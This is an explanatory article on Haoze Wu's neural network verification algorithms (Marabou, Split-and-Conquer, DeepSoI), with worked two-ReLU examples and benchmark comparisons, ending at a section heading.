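# Haoze Wu's algorithms for verifying neural networks: parallel search, sum of infeasibilities and certified robustness under distribution shift

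## What it means to verify a neural network, and Wu's part in it

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do. A verifier takes a trained network and a precise statement about it, for instance that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is near and on a collision course. It either proves the statement for every input it covers or produces an input that violates it. Those inputs usually fill a continuous region, so nobody can check them one by one. The main obstacle is running time, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and most research in the field aims to avoid that growth in practice.

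Haoze Wu worked on such methods as a doctoral student at Stanford University from 2018 to 2024, under Clark Barrett. Wu's thesis is titled "Bridging the Gap Between Automated Logical Reasoning and Machine Learning", and Wu's curriculum vitae describes both using automated reasoning to verify systems with learned components and using machine learning to improve automated reasoners. Marabou, an open-source verifier that Wu helped build, is part of the verification work. Wu is now an assistant professor at Amherst College. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page still lists Wu among the graduate students, and lists Barrett as a co-director. The center's *Research* page names Marabou as a tool in one of its flagship projects, on controllers for autonomous vehicles. The center's pages show no other link to Wu, and Wu's papers give Stanford University as the affiliation.

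### Networks, properties and queries

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from earlier layers by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. In verification research, this is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x). A ReLU has two phases. In the active phase its output equals its input, and in the inactive phase its output is zero (an input of exactly zero fits both). A neuron is a linear function once its phase is known, so the difficulty of verification comes from not knowing the phases in advance.

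A property has the form "inputs in this region imply outputs in that region". Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard example of robustness for a classifier: if an input lies within a distance ε of a given image, then the score for the correct label exceeds the score for every other label. To check a property, a verifier looks for a violation. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, give each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and collect three groups of constraints:

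- every neuron's input equals its weighted sum plus bias;
- every ReLU's output equals max(0, input);
- the network's input lies in the stated region, and its output lies outside the stated region.

Together these form the verification query. If some assignment of numbers to the variables meets all the constraints, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and the assignment contains a counter-example to the property. If no assignment does, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds.

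A network with two ReLUs illustrates most of what follows. Its input x ranges over [-1, 1], and its outputs are h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(-x). One possible claim about this network is that h1 + h2 is always below 0.8. Query A is the negation of that claim, that h1 + h2 is at least 0.8 for some x. It is SAT, since x = 1 gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. Another possible claim is that h1 and h2 never both reach 0.4. Query B is the negation of that claim, that h1 and h2 are both at least 0.4 for some x. It is UNSAT, because x and -x cannot both be positive.

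### Proof compared with attack

An adversarial attack can look for violations with less computation than a verifier needs. It is a heuristic search for a small change to an input that makes the network answer wrongly. A successful attack disproves the property as conclusively as a verifier could. A failed attack does not settle whether the property holds, so an attack on Query B would find no violation but could not show that none exists.

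In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested how far the inputs of a collision-avoidance network could move before its advice changed. Around one of their five test points, their verifier found a change of advice when each input could move by up to 0.05. It also proved, in about eleven minutes, that no change was possible when each could move by up to 0.025. The true threshold therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05. An attack could have found only the upper limit.

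Liu and colleagues define a verifier as sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. They define it as complete if it also never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Many fast verifiers are incomplete. Marabou and its predecessor Reluplex are designed to be both sound and complete, at least for ReLU networks.

A proof still covers only the inputs that somebody specified. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can formalise what separates a handwritten 2 from a 7 in all common styles, which is why people train a network to do it. They can precisely state narrower properties, such as that all images close to a given 2 should count as a 2. For perception tasks, a verified property therefore usually describes neighbourhoods of chosen examples, and its usefulness depends on how well those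 neighbourhoods match the changes a network will meet in use.

### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, by running the input through the network and looking at the output, but a method guaranteed to find solutions quickly could also quickly solve a large family of famously hard problems.

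For the other half, they showed how to encode the logic puzzle 3-SAT as a network. The goal of the puzzle is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. True is written as 1 and false as 0. Then "not q" becomes 1 - q, and the clause "q1 or q2 or q3" becomes 1 - ReLU(1 - q1 - q2 - q3), which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 otherwise. With n clauses, the query is whether the clause values can add up to n. The inputs are real numbers, so a few extra ReLUs keep them close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and nobody knows how to build such a verifier.

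If a ReLU's input can be negative or positive within the region of interest, its phase is undecided. With n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2^n combinations of phases, or four in the two-ReLU example. Each combination is easy to check on its own, because fixing all the phases leaves only linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently. But there can be too many combinations to check one by one. With 300 undecided ReLUs there are up to 2^300, a number with 91 digits.

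| Phase of first ReLU | Phase of second ReLU | What remains | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x = 0, h1 = h2 = 0 | no solution | no solution |
| active | inactive | x from 0 to 1, h1 = x, h2 = 0 | x from 0.8 to 1 | no solution |
| inactive | active | x from -1 to 0, h1 = 0, h2 = -x | x from -1 to -0.8 | no solution |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0, h1 = h2 = 0 | no solution | no solution |

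The search could stop at the second row for query A, but it needs all four rows for query B. In general, one satisfying case is enough to answer SAT, while an UNSAT answer requires ruling out every case in some way.

### The Planet relaxation

Verifiers avoid most of the cases by first solving an easier problem. A convex relaxation replaces each ReLU with looser constraints that keep every true solution and may let in some false ones. The version that Wu and co-authors use comes from Ehlers, and its name, the Planet relaxation, from Ehlers's solver. If a ReLU's input lies between a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above zero, the relaxation requires three things:

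- output ≥ 0
- output ≥ input
- output ≤ u(input - l)/(u - l)

On a graph of output against input, the true ReLU is a bent line, and these three constraints allow every point in the triangle between it and the straight line joining its ends. All three are linear, so the relaxed query is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently.

If the relaxed query has no solution, neither does the original, and the property holds. If it has a solution that also satisfies the true ReLUs, the property fails. But a solution may satisfy only the relaxation, as happens in the example. Both ReLUs have inputs between -1 and 1, so the upper constraints become h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 - x)/2. At x = 0, these allow each output to be as large as 0.5. The assignment x = 0, h1 = h2 = 0.5 therefore satisfies the relaxed Query A, since the sum is 1, and the relaxed Query B, since both outputs exceed 0.4. Yet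 both ReLUs actually output zero at x = 0. Query A has real solutions at other values of x and Query B has none, so this false solution alone does not show whether a query has a real one.

The relaxation can still rule out some queries here. Adding the two upper constraints gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1 for every x, so a query that requires a sum of 1.2 would be UNSAT without any case analysis. A relaxation can prove more when l and u are closer together, because the triangle is thinner. If both fall on the same side of zero, the triangle collapses to a line and the phase is fixed. Ehlers obtains first bounds by interval arithmetic, starting from the known range of the inputs (pixel values between 0 and 1, for example) and working through the network. The method then minimises and maximises each neuron's value over the relaxation, with the property's constraints included, and uses the narrower ranges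 to build a tighter relaxation. Verifiers can repeat this step, called bound tightening, as long as the improvement is worth the extra computation.

### Reluplex

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues raised that limit to hundreds of neurons with Reluplex, which extends the Simplex algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex puts off dealing with the ReLUs for as long as possible, because many may turn out not to matter.

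1. Treat each ReLU's input and output as two separate variables, set the ReLU constraints aside, and use Simplex to find values that satisfy the linear equations and bounds. If there are none, this branch of the search is UNSAT.
2. Check the values against the ReLUs. If every output equals max(0, input), the query is SAT.
3. Otherwise pick a violated ReLU and repair it, by changing its output to match its input or its input to match its output. This may upset the linear equations, so return to step 1.
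4. If the same ReLU keeps needing repair, split on it: create one sub-query in which it is active and one in which it is inactive, and solve each. If both are UNSAT, so is the query they came from.

The 2017 experiments split after five repairs, a threshold the team chose by trial. (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, give the original setting as 20.)

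The procedure solves Query A without step 4. Starting with every variable at zero, Simplex has to raise h1 + h2 to 0.8 and can do so by setting h1 = 0.8. The first ReLU then has input 0 and output 0.8, which violates its constraint. Reluplex raises the input to 0.8, and the linear equations then force x to 0.8 and the second ReLU's input to -0.8. The second ReLU's output is already 0, which is correct for a negative input. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.8 is a counter-example.

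For query B, simplex sets h1 = h2 = 0.4 with x = 0, which violates both ReLUs. Repairing the first moves x to 0.4, which leaves the second with input -0.4 and output 0.4. Repairing the second moves x to -0.4, which breaks the first again. The repairs could alternate forever, and only a split ends them. If the first ReLU is active, x is at least 0, so h2 must be 0; if it is inactive, h1 must be 0. Both sub-queries contradict the required value of 0.4, so the answer is UNSAT. Wu and colleagues single out this cycling as a weakness of Reluplex, which repairs a ReLU without accounting for the linear constraints the repair may break.

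In practice, Reluplex would resolve a case this simple earlier, through bound tightening. A ReLU can output at least 0.4 only in its active phase, so the first ReLU implies x ≥ 0.4 and the second implies -x ≥ 0.4, which is a contradiction found without any repair or split. On larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, bound tightening determined the phases of all the others.

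Their test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Reluplex solved all eight simple SAT queries within the four-hour limit, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and four general-purpose logic solvers each solved at most two. Realistic properties took far more computation. One of them bounds the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four, after about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits. That is a minute fraction of 2^300 cases, but still a lot of computation for one property of small networks. Reluplex also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and although it monitored the rounding errors, the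 team acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

### Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, appeared in 2019 in a paper by Guy Katz and twelve co-authors, including Wu. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes that first version as a "from-scratch re-implementation" of Reluplex. It had its own Simplex engine, whereas Reluplex relied on an external one, and it supported the maximum function as well as ReLUs. It made only limited use of the network's layered structure to tighten bounds.

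The later changes were more substantial, and Wu is first author of the paper that documents them. Marabou 2.0 handles more than ten kinds of non-linear constraint and runs a layer-by-layer bound analysis each time the search reaches a new state. Split-and-Conquer, the parallel algorithm from Wu's 2020 paper, divides hard queries among processors. DeepSoI, from the 2022 paper, has replaced Reluplex as the default procedure at each search state. It uses a measure of how far a candidate solution violates all the ReLUs together, rather than repairing them one at a time.

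## The two search algorithms: splitting the query and minimising its violations

A complete verifier has to divide a query into cases and search for a solution within each one. Split-and-Conquer deals with how to divide the query, and DeepSoI with how to search each case.

### Split-and-Conquer

A sub-query's running time is hard to predict. If a verifier divides a query once into eight parts for eight processors, seven may finish within a minute while the eighth runs for hours. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Split-and-Conquer, therefore keeps a queue of sub-queries, each with its own time limit, and divides any that exceed their limit into smaller ones.

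1. Divide the original query into N0 parts, one per processor, and put them in the queue with a first time limit T0.
2. Whenever a processor is free, it takes the next sub-query and runs a complete verifier (in 2020, Reluplex) on it for at most the time allowed.
3. If the verifier finds a solution, the original query is SAT and everything stops.
4. If the verifier proves the sub-query UNSAT, drop it.
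5. If time runs out, divide the sub-query into N parts and put them in the queue, with the old limit multiplied by a factor F.
6. If no sub-queries remain, the original query is UNSAT.

In the main experiments, N was 4, F was 1.5, and T0 in seconds was a tenth of the network's size. For a network of size 300, the first time limit is therefore 30 seconds. If a sub-query times out, its parts get 45 seconds each, and their parts get 67.5. A shorter first limit, a smaller factor or a larger N makes the algorithm divide the query more, while an infinite first limit makes it divide the query only once. The sub-queries are independent, so the processors share only the queue. The algorithm is based on Cube-and-Conquer, which divides very hard Boolean satisfiability problems in a similar way.

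Split-and-Conquer is sound and complete if the underlying verifier is, and if the parts of every division together cover the query they came from. Each part keeps the original constraints and adds some extra ones, so a solution to any part also solves the original query. Conversely, a solution to the original query must lie in some part at every level of division, so if the verifier refutes every final sub-query, the original query has no solution. The algorithm also terminates under modest assumptions, provided F is above 1.

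The obvious cost is that a call to the verifier that times out is mostly wasted work. Wu and colleagues prove that on UNSAT queries fewer than 1/N of the calls can end this way. To see why, draw the process as a tree, with the original query at the root and an edge from each divided query to each of its parts. Exactly one edge leads into each call, so there are as many calls as edges. The root has N0 outgoing edges and each timed-out call has N. If t calls time out, the total number of calls is therefore N0 + Nt, and the fraction that time out is

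t / (N0 + Nt) < t / (Nt) = 1/N.

With eight initial parts, N = 4 and ten timeouts, there are 48 calls, and about 21% of them time out. (In the published proof, the root also counts as a timed-out call, so N must be no larger than N0.) The argument holds only for UNSAT queries, because a SAT answer can stop the process before the new parts have run. It also limits only the number of wasted calls. The share of wasted time can be larger than 1/N, because every timed-out call uses its whole time limit while others may finish early.

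### Splitting on inputs or on ReLUs

The algorithm does not specify how to divide a query. One way is to split the range of an input variable. If an input lies between -2 and 1, for example, one part covers the values below -0.5 and the other covers the rest. The verifier then recomputes the bounds on every neuron, and the narrower input range may settle the phases of some ReLUs. A simple rule is to split the input with the widest range. An earlier version of Marabou chose the input by running the network on many samples, which took a lot of time.

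Input splitting suits the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, but it works badly on images. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixels with equal weights, and every pixel has the same range. Halving the range of one pixel narrows the range of the neuron's input by 1/1,568, which will rarely settle its phase. Halving the range of every pixel would halve the range of the neuron's input, but it would create 2^784 parts.

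The 2020 paper added the alternative of splitting on a ReLU. The ReLU must be inactive in one part and active in the other, so each split fixes the phase of at least one ReLU, regardless of the number of inputs. In Marabou 2.0, Wu and colleagues made input splitting the default only for networks with at most ten inputs.

Query B, which requires h1 and h2 both to be at least 0.4, needs only one split of this kind. As in the Reluplex example, both phases of the first ReLU contradict the query. With two initial parts, both calls therefore return UNSAT, the queue empties and the search ends. Cutting the input range at x = 0 would work just as well, because the network has a single input and the cut fixes the phase of both ReLUs.

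### Polarity and iterative propagation

A good split produces parts that are easier than the original query and about as hard as each other. Wu and colleagues compare a split whose parts take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose parts take 150 and 160. Both need 310 seconds of computation, but on two processors the first finishes after 300 seconds and the second after 160. Many splits are worse than either, because one or both parts take about as long as the undivided query or longer.

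Since nobody can know these times beforehand, the algorithm uses a cheap substitute. If a ReLU's input lies between a and b, with a below zero and b above it, its polarity is

p = (a + b) / (b - a).

A range of [-1, 1] gives a polarity of 0, [-1, 9] gives 0.8 and [-2, 1] gives -1/3. When the polarity is near 1, the active part keeps almost the whole range, while the inactive part fixes the output at zero and often tightens many bounds in later layers, so the inactive part is probably much easier to solve. A polarity near 0 suggests a more even split.

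The algorithm therefore splits on the ReLU with polarity closest to 0 among the first 5% of the undecided ReLUs, counting from the input side. Early ReLUs feed more of the network, so settling one tends to tighten more bounds. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) extends the same formula to networks with sign functions in place of ReLUs.

The search also uses polarity to choose which phase to try first, starting with the active phase if polarity is positive and the inactive phase if it is negative. The wider side of the range seems more likely to contain a solution, and one solution ends the search. On an UNSAT query the verifier has to refute both sides, so the order should matter little. The same rule guides Reluplex's repairs. Suppose a ReLU has an input range of [-2, 1], a current input of -1 and a current output of 1. Reluplex could raise the input to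 1 or lower the output to 0. The polarity is negative, so it lowers the output.

ReLUs with very uneven ranges make poor splits, but a preprocessing step called iterative propagation can sometimes fix their phases before the search begins. For each undecided ReLU, it temporarily imposes the phase that looks easier to refute, the one with the smaller part of the range, and runs the verifier for a short time (two seconds in the main experiments). If the verifier returns UNSAT, that phase is impossible, so the step permanently fixes the ReLU in the other phase. If time runs out, the ReLU stays undecided. Each newly fixed phase may help other tests succeed, so the step repeats on the remaining ReLUs until a full pass fixes nothing.

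On Query B, testing the inactive phase of the first ReLU immediately gives UNSAT, because h1 would be 0. The step therefore fixes that ReLU as active, and bound tightening then refutes the query without splitting. Iterative propagation is inspired by look-ahead, a technique in Boolean satisfiability that tries a choice before committing to it. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a more recent use of look-ahead in Marabou, during the search instead of before it.

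### The sum of infeasibilities

Split-and-Conquer still needs a verifier for each sub-query, and Reluplex can spend a long time repairing one ReLU at the expense of another. The relaxation alone is no better as a guide, since its solver stops at the first assignment that meets the relaxed constraints, however badly that assignment violates the true ReLUs. In 2022, Wu and colleagues proposed measuring the violation and minimising it. They define the error of a ReLU as

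error = min(output - input, output).

The Planet relaxation keeps the output at or above both zero and the input, so neither term can be negative. The first term is zero in the active phase, when the output equals the input, and the second is zero in the inactive phase, when the output is zero. The error is therefore zero exactly when the ReLU constraint holds. The sum of infeasibilities (SoI) is the total error over all the ReLUs. An assignment solves the query if and only if it satisfies the relaxation and its SoI is zero.

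The name comes from convex optimisation, where it refers to the total distance of variables from their permitted ranges. That sum is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a standard solver can follow it downhill to the lowest point. The SoI used here is concave, because each error is the smaller of two linear functions. Query A, which asks for h1 + h2 of at least 0.8, has a real solution at x = 1, h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and another at x = -1, h1 = 0, h2 = 1, and the SoI is zero at both. Halfway between them, at the false solution x = 0, h1 = h2 = 0.5, each ReLU has an error of 0.5 and the SoI is 1. On such a surface, a solver that only moves downhill can get stuck at a low point that is not the lowest.

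Choosing one of the two terms for every ReLU makes the sum linear, so a linear-programming solver can find its minimum over the relaxation. Wu and co-authors call such a set of choices a phase pattern, and the minimum is the pattern's cost. A chosen term is never smaller than the ReLU's true error, so if a pattern's cost is zero, the SoI is also zero at the point the solver found, and that point is a real counter-example. Choosing a term changes only the objective, not the constraints, so it does not force the ReLU into the corresponding phase. With n ReLUs there are 2^n patterns, so the remaining task is to find a good one without trying them all.

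### DeepSoI

DeepSoI searches the patterns at random, favouring those with low cost. It uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a complicated probability distribution. Here the distribution gives each pattern a weight of exp(-β × cost), where the setting β controls how strongly the search favours low costs.

1. Solve the relaxation. If it has no solution, return UNSAT. If the solution satisfies all the ReLUs, return SAT.
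2. Otherwise, choose for each ReLU the term that matches its phase in that solution, and compute the pattern's cost.
3. Pick a ReLU at random, switch it to its other term, and solve the linear program for the new pattern.
4. Move to the new pattern with probability min(1, exp(-β × cost increase)). If the search rejects the move, it keeps the old pattern.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cost is zero (SAT), the search has tried every pattern (UNSAT), or it has rejected T moves (UNKNOWN).

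The search always accepts a move that lowers the total violation or leaves it unchanged. With β = 10, the value used in the experiments, it accepts an increase of 0.1 about 37% of the time and an increase of 0.5 less than 1% of the time. Accepting occasional increases lets the search leave a pattern whose total violation is lower than that of all its neighbours but still above zero. Each new linear program differs from the last only in its objective, so the solver can continue from its previous solution.

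The two example queries have four patterns each:

| Term for first ReLU | Term for second ReLU | Sum to minimise | Cost for Query A | Cost for Query B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | h1 + h2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| active | inactive | h1 + h2 - x | 0 | 0.6 |
| inactive | active | h1 + h2 + x | 0 | 0.6 |
| inactive | inactive | h1 + h2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose the relaxation's first solution for Query A has x = 0. Both ReLUs then have an input of zero, which counts as active, so the search starts in the top row. The terms are h1 - x and h2 + x. Their sum is h1 + h2, which cannot reach zero because the query requires it to be at least 0.8. Switching the second ReLU's term changes the sum to h1 + h2 - x, which reaches zero when h1 = x, h2 = 0 and x is at least 0.8. For example, x = 0.8 is a real counter-example. Switching the first ReLU's term instead leads to a counter-example between x =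 -1 and x = -0.8, so the search succeeds after one move in either case.

For Query B, h1 and h2 must each be at least 0.4, so the minimum sum in the top row is again 0.8. In the second row, a large x would reduce the sum, but the relaxation requires h2 ≤ (1 - x)/2. Since h2 is at least 0.4, x can be at most 0.2, and the minimum sum is 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6. By symmetry, the third row also gives 0.6. No pattern reaches zero, which proves the query UNSAT, but DeepSoI would have to try all four to conclude this. From either pattern with a minimum sum of 0.6, every move raises that minimum by 0.2, and the search accepts such a move only about 14% of the time. With T = 2, the setting in the main experiments, roughly three runs in four would reject the first two such moves and return UNKNOWN.

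Trying every pattern is impractical on a real network. As DeepSoI keeps running, the probability that it has sampled every pattern converges to 1, so it would eventually find a solution if one exists. Wu and colleagues have no guarantee of how soon it would do so.

### DeepSoI inside a complete search

Wu and colleagues run DeepSoI within an ordinary case-splitting search so that the verifier always reaches an answer. At each state, the search tightens the bounds and then calls DeepSoI. If the result is UNKNOWN, the search splits on a ReLU and repeats the process on both halves. Once every ReLU's phase is fixed, the relaxation is exact and step 1 of DeepSoI gives a definite answer. Randomness therefore affects how long the search takes but not whether its answer is right. Solving the linear programs can also help with UNSAT queries, because the Simplex algorithm may derive tighter bounds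 that the search can keep.

DeepSoI's moves also indicate where to split. Each ReLU has a score, its pseudo-impact, which starts at zero. Whenever the search proposes switching that ReLU's term, it computes the absolute change in cost, Δ, and updates the score whether or not it accepts the move:

new score = γ × old score + (1 - γ) × Δ.

With γ = 0.5, as in the experiments, the latest change has a weight of one half and older changes count for progressively less. In Query B the first switch changes the cost from 0.8 to 0.6, which gives the chosen ReLU a score of 0.1. The search splits on the ReLU with the highest score, because fixing its phase should change the SoI a lot, either down towards a solution or up towards a proof that none exists. The scores mean little until the search has collected some changes, so for roughly the first three levels of splits it uses a fixed rule, such as the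 one based on polarity.

Reluplex can cycle on Query B because its repairs may break the linear constraints. DeepSoI stays within the relaxation and evaluates each move by the total error of all the ReLUs, so shifting an error from one ReLU to another does not count as progress.

*PEREGRiNN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) introduced PeregriNN, a verifier that is closer to DeepSoI because it too gives the linear-programming solver an objective. It minimises a weighted sum of output minus input over the ReLUs, which corresponds to using only the active term of each error. The weights push the remaining discrepancy towards the earliest undecided layer, and the search then splits on the neuron with the largest discrepancy in that layer. This takes one linear program per state and no random search. However, a correctly inactive ReLU with a negative input still adds to the sum, so the minimum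 may not be a real solution. In Query A the two ReLUs are in the same layer and have equal weights, so the objective is equivalent to minimising h1 + h2. The lowest value of h1 + h2 is 0.8, which the solver can reach at the real counter-example x = 0.8, h1 = 0.8, h2 = 0 or at the false one x = 0, h1 = h2 = 0.4. The SoI is 0 at the real counter-example and 0.8 at the false one. Wu and colleagues suggest that PeregriNN's objective could guide the first step of DeepSoI.

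The SoI also works for other activation functions made of linear pieces, since they have an error similar to the ReLU's. *Soy* (2023) applies the same kind of random minimisation to control problems in which a system switches between linear modes.

DeepSoI also gives Marabou a second way to use several processors. In what Wu and colleagues call portfolio mode, every processor works on the whole query with a different random seed, and the solving time is that of the fastest run. In Marabou's README file, the developers recommend this mode for fewer than about 30 parallel threads and suggest Split-and-Conquer for more. According to a tutorial by Isac (2026), *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, Split-and-Conquer was still an option in July 2026, but users could not combine it with the option to produce a checkable proof of an UNSAT answer.

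## Results on benchmarks and in the VNN-COMP competition

Wu and co-authors tested each algorithm in the paper that introduced it. They switched parts of the algorithm on and off within Marabou and ran other verifiers on the same queries. The yearly VNN-COMP competition compares whole tools on queries proposed by many teams, so its results measure Marabou's overall performance but not how much each algorithm contributes to it.

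### Split-and-Conquer in 2020

Wu and colleagues assembled 680 queries from three sources. Of these, 180 check four safety properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Another 200 involve two networks that use a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. These queries test whether small changes in pixel brightness could push the estimate off by three or nine metres. The other 300 test whether small changes to a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection could make a classifier report a particular wrong digit. Each query had a one-hour limit.

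| Verifier | Processors | ACAS Xu (180) | Taxiway images (200) | Digits (300) | All (680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, sequential | 1 | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
| Marabou, input splitting | 8 | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| Marabou, ReLU splitting | 8 | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| Marabou, full method | 8 | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |
| Neurify | 8 | 172 | 181 | 180 | 533 |

The full method splits on inputs for ACAS Xu and on ReLUs for the image networks, and adds the polarity-based search order and iterative propagation. It solved 107 more queries than sequential Marabou, but it had eight times the processors, so the gain reflects both a better method and more hardware. Among the rows with eight processors, which make a cleaner comparison, most of the gain comes from the choice of split. Using the better kind of split for each family would have solved 559 queries, and the search order and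 iterative propagation together added 15.

On the image networks, input splitting with eight processors did worse than the sequential version, which used one processor and no splitting. These networks have 128 to 2,048 inputs, so narrowing one input leaves each part about as hard as the original query, and the eight processors work on eight near-copies of the same problem. When a part reaches its time limit, which starts at 10 to 40 seconds for the digit networks, Marabou abandons that attempt and starts on four more near-copies. The sequential version can spend the whole hour on a single search. All the losses were on UNSAT queries, where Marabou must refute every part. On the digit networks, the number of UNSAT queries solved fell from 140 to 78, while the number of SAT queries solved rose from 11 to 19 because a solution in any one part is enough.

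Neurify, a verifier that relies on symbolic bounds and rapid splitting, solved 41 fewer queries than the full method but averaged only 44 seconds per solved query, compared with about 300 for Marabou. Those averages cover different sets of queries, but the gap was even wider on the UNSAT queries for ACAS Xu, where the two tools solved almost the same number. Neurify averaged 11 seconds on 133 of them and Marabou 410 seconds on 131. Neurify solved very few queries after the first 25 minutes, possibly because eager splitting makes the number of sub-regions grow too quickly. With a time limit of a few minutes, it would have been the better choice for many of these queries.

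Iterative propagation also helps only on longer runs. The full method was behind the same configuration without this step until about 500 seconds, then overtook it. In a separate test on 120 queries, longer trials fixed more ReLUs, up to about 19%, but trials longer than eight seconds per ReLU did not reduce total running time further.

The team also tried Split-and-Conquer on a cloud service, with between 4 and 1,000 workers. They chose five of the hardest UNSAT ACAS Xu queries that Marabou could solve within two hours on four cores. Running time fell steadily up to a little over a hundred workers, then levelled off at a few minutes per query. The results are encouraging but narrow, since they cover five queries on networks with five inputs. The experiments used only input splitting, and the team left the scaling of ReLU splitting to future work.

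### DeepSoI in 2022

Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI on larger networks, using a single thread and again a time limit of one hour. They ran 990 queries, 90 on each of 11 networks with between 512 and 5,196 ReLUs. Some networks classify digits, small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs, and others estimate a position on a taxiway.

The main test compares two versions of Marabou's search with the same initial bounds and the same branching rule, taken from the 2020 work. One version only solves the relaxation at each state, and the other runs DeepSoI there. Two outside baselines ran on the same queries. The first baseline is a mixed-integer encoding that represents each ReLU's phase as a 0-or-1 variable, with the commercial optimiser Gurobi doing the search. The second is ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that over-approximates the set of possible network outputs and then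 refines the approximation.

| Method | Digits (270) | Taxiway images (270) | CIFAR-10 (270) | Traffic signs (180) | All (990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation only, 2020 branching rule | 92 | 127 | 65 | 180 | 463 |
| DeepSoI, 2020 branching rule | 136 | 237 | 161 | 179 | 711 |
| DeepSoI, pseudo-impact branching | 136 | 248 | 166 | 180 | 730 |
| Mixed-integer encoding | 129 | 219 | 144 | 180 | 673 |
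| ERAN, better of two settings | 128 | 218 | 149 | 168 | 663 |

(In three rows the published total differs by one or two from the sum of the published results for each network.)

With everything else held fixed, DeepSoI raised the number of solved queries by 248, an increase of more than 50%. This is the strongest evidence for any single technique in the two papers. On one taxiway network, it solved 70 queries instead of 2. The traffic-sign queries were too easy to show a difference. Pseudo-impact branching solved 19 more queries overall than the older rule, but solved only 31 to the older rule's 36 on one of the three digit networks.

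The baselines won on some of the smaller networks. The mixed-integer encoding beat the best DeepSoI configuration on four of the 11 networks, by one to seven queries, and ERAN beat that configuration on three. ERAN also solved more queries overall when the time limit was under about 30 seconds. DeepSoI solved 57 more queries than the mixed-integer encoding overall, and two larger networks, one for taxiway images and one for CIFAR-10, account for 52 of them. Wu and colleagues suggest that DeepSoI spends longer at each search state, which wastes time when quick splitting would solve the query.

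PeregriNN could read only the digit networks, where it solved 121 of 270 queries and DeepSoI solved 136. On the full set, the two DeepSoI configurations running in parallel on two threads solved 742 queries, while ERAN with two threads solved 673. Most of that advantage was on SAT queries, as one might expect of a method that searches for solutions.

The comparison leaves out verifiers that run on graphics processors (GPUs), including α,β-CROWN, which had won the 2021 competition. Wu and colleagues say the comparison with ERAN is fair because ERAN can run on ordinary processors, as their prototype does. They add that they did not aim to show that their method outperforms every leading verifier, and that it could be combined with GPU acceleration. The comparison is a reasonable way to judge the algorithm, but it is little help to someone who has a GPU and wants the fastest tool.

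### Improving on an attack

DeepSoI's strength on SAT queries would matter less if an adversarial attack could find the same counter-examples with less computation. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a leading attack algorithm, on 40 images for each of the three digit networks to find the smallest change that made the network answer wrongly. They then used their verifier to look for a smaller change, lowering the permitted size by 2% at a time until the verifier proved that no counter-example remained or reached a 30-minute timeout.

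The verifier found a smaller change in 53.3% of the 120 cases. The average reduction was 26.3% and the largest was 58%. Using the attack alone would therefore have overstated the robustness of many of these networks' answers. The test covers only small networks that classify digits. The verifier also started from the attack's result, so the test supports using the two together.

### How VNN-COMP works

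The first VNN-COMP, in 2020, was a friendly event at which teams ran their own tools. Since 2021, the organisers have run every tool on machines rented from Amazon. Teams can choose a machine with many CPUs or one with a GPU, which cost roughly the same.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current scoring. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer, whether a proof or a counter-example, loses 150 for each wrong one, and gets zero for a timeout. Each benchmark is a set of related queries. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up the scaled scores. A tool that supports few kinds of network therefore ranks low even if it does well on those.

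The VNN-COMP rules have changed enough that scores from different years are not comparable. In 2021 and 2022, a wrong answer carried a 100-point penalty, and the fastest tools earned a small bonus. In 2021, tools did not have to supply their counter-examples, so when they disagreed, the organisers often had to treat the one that differed from the rest as wrong. The organisers have required counter-examples since 2022.

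### Marabou's record

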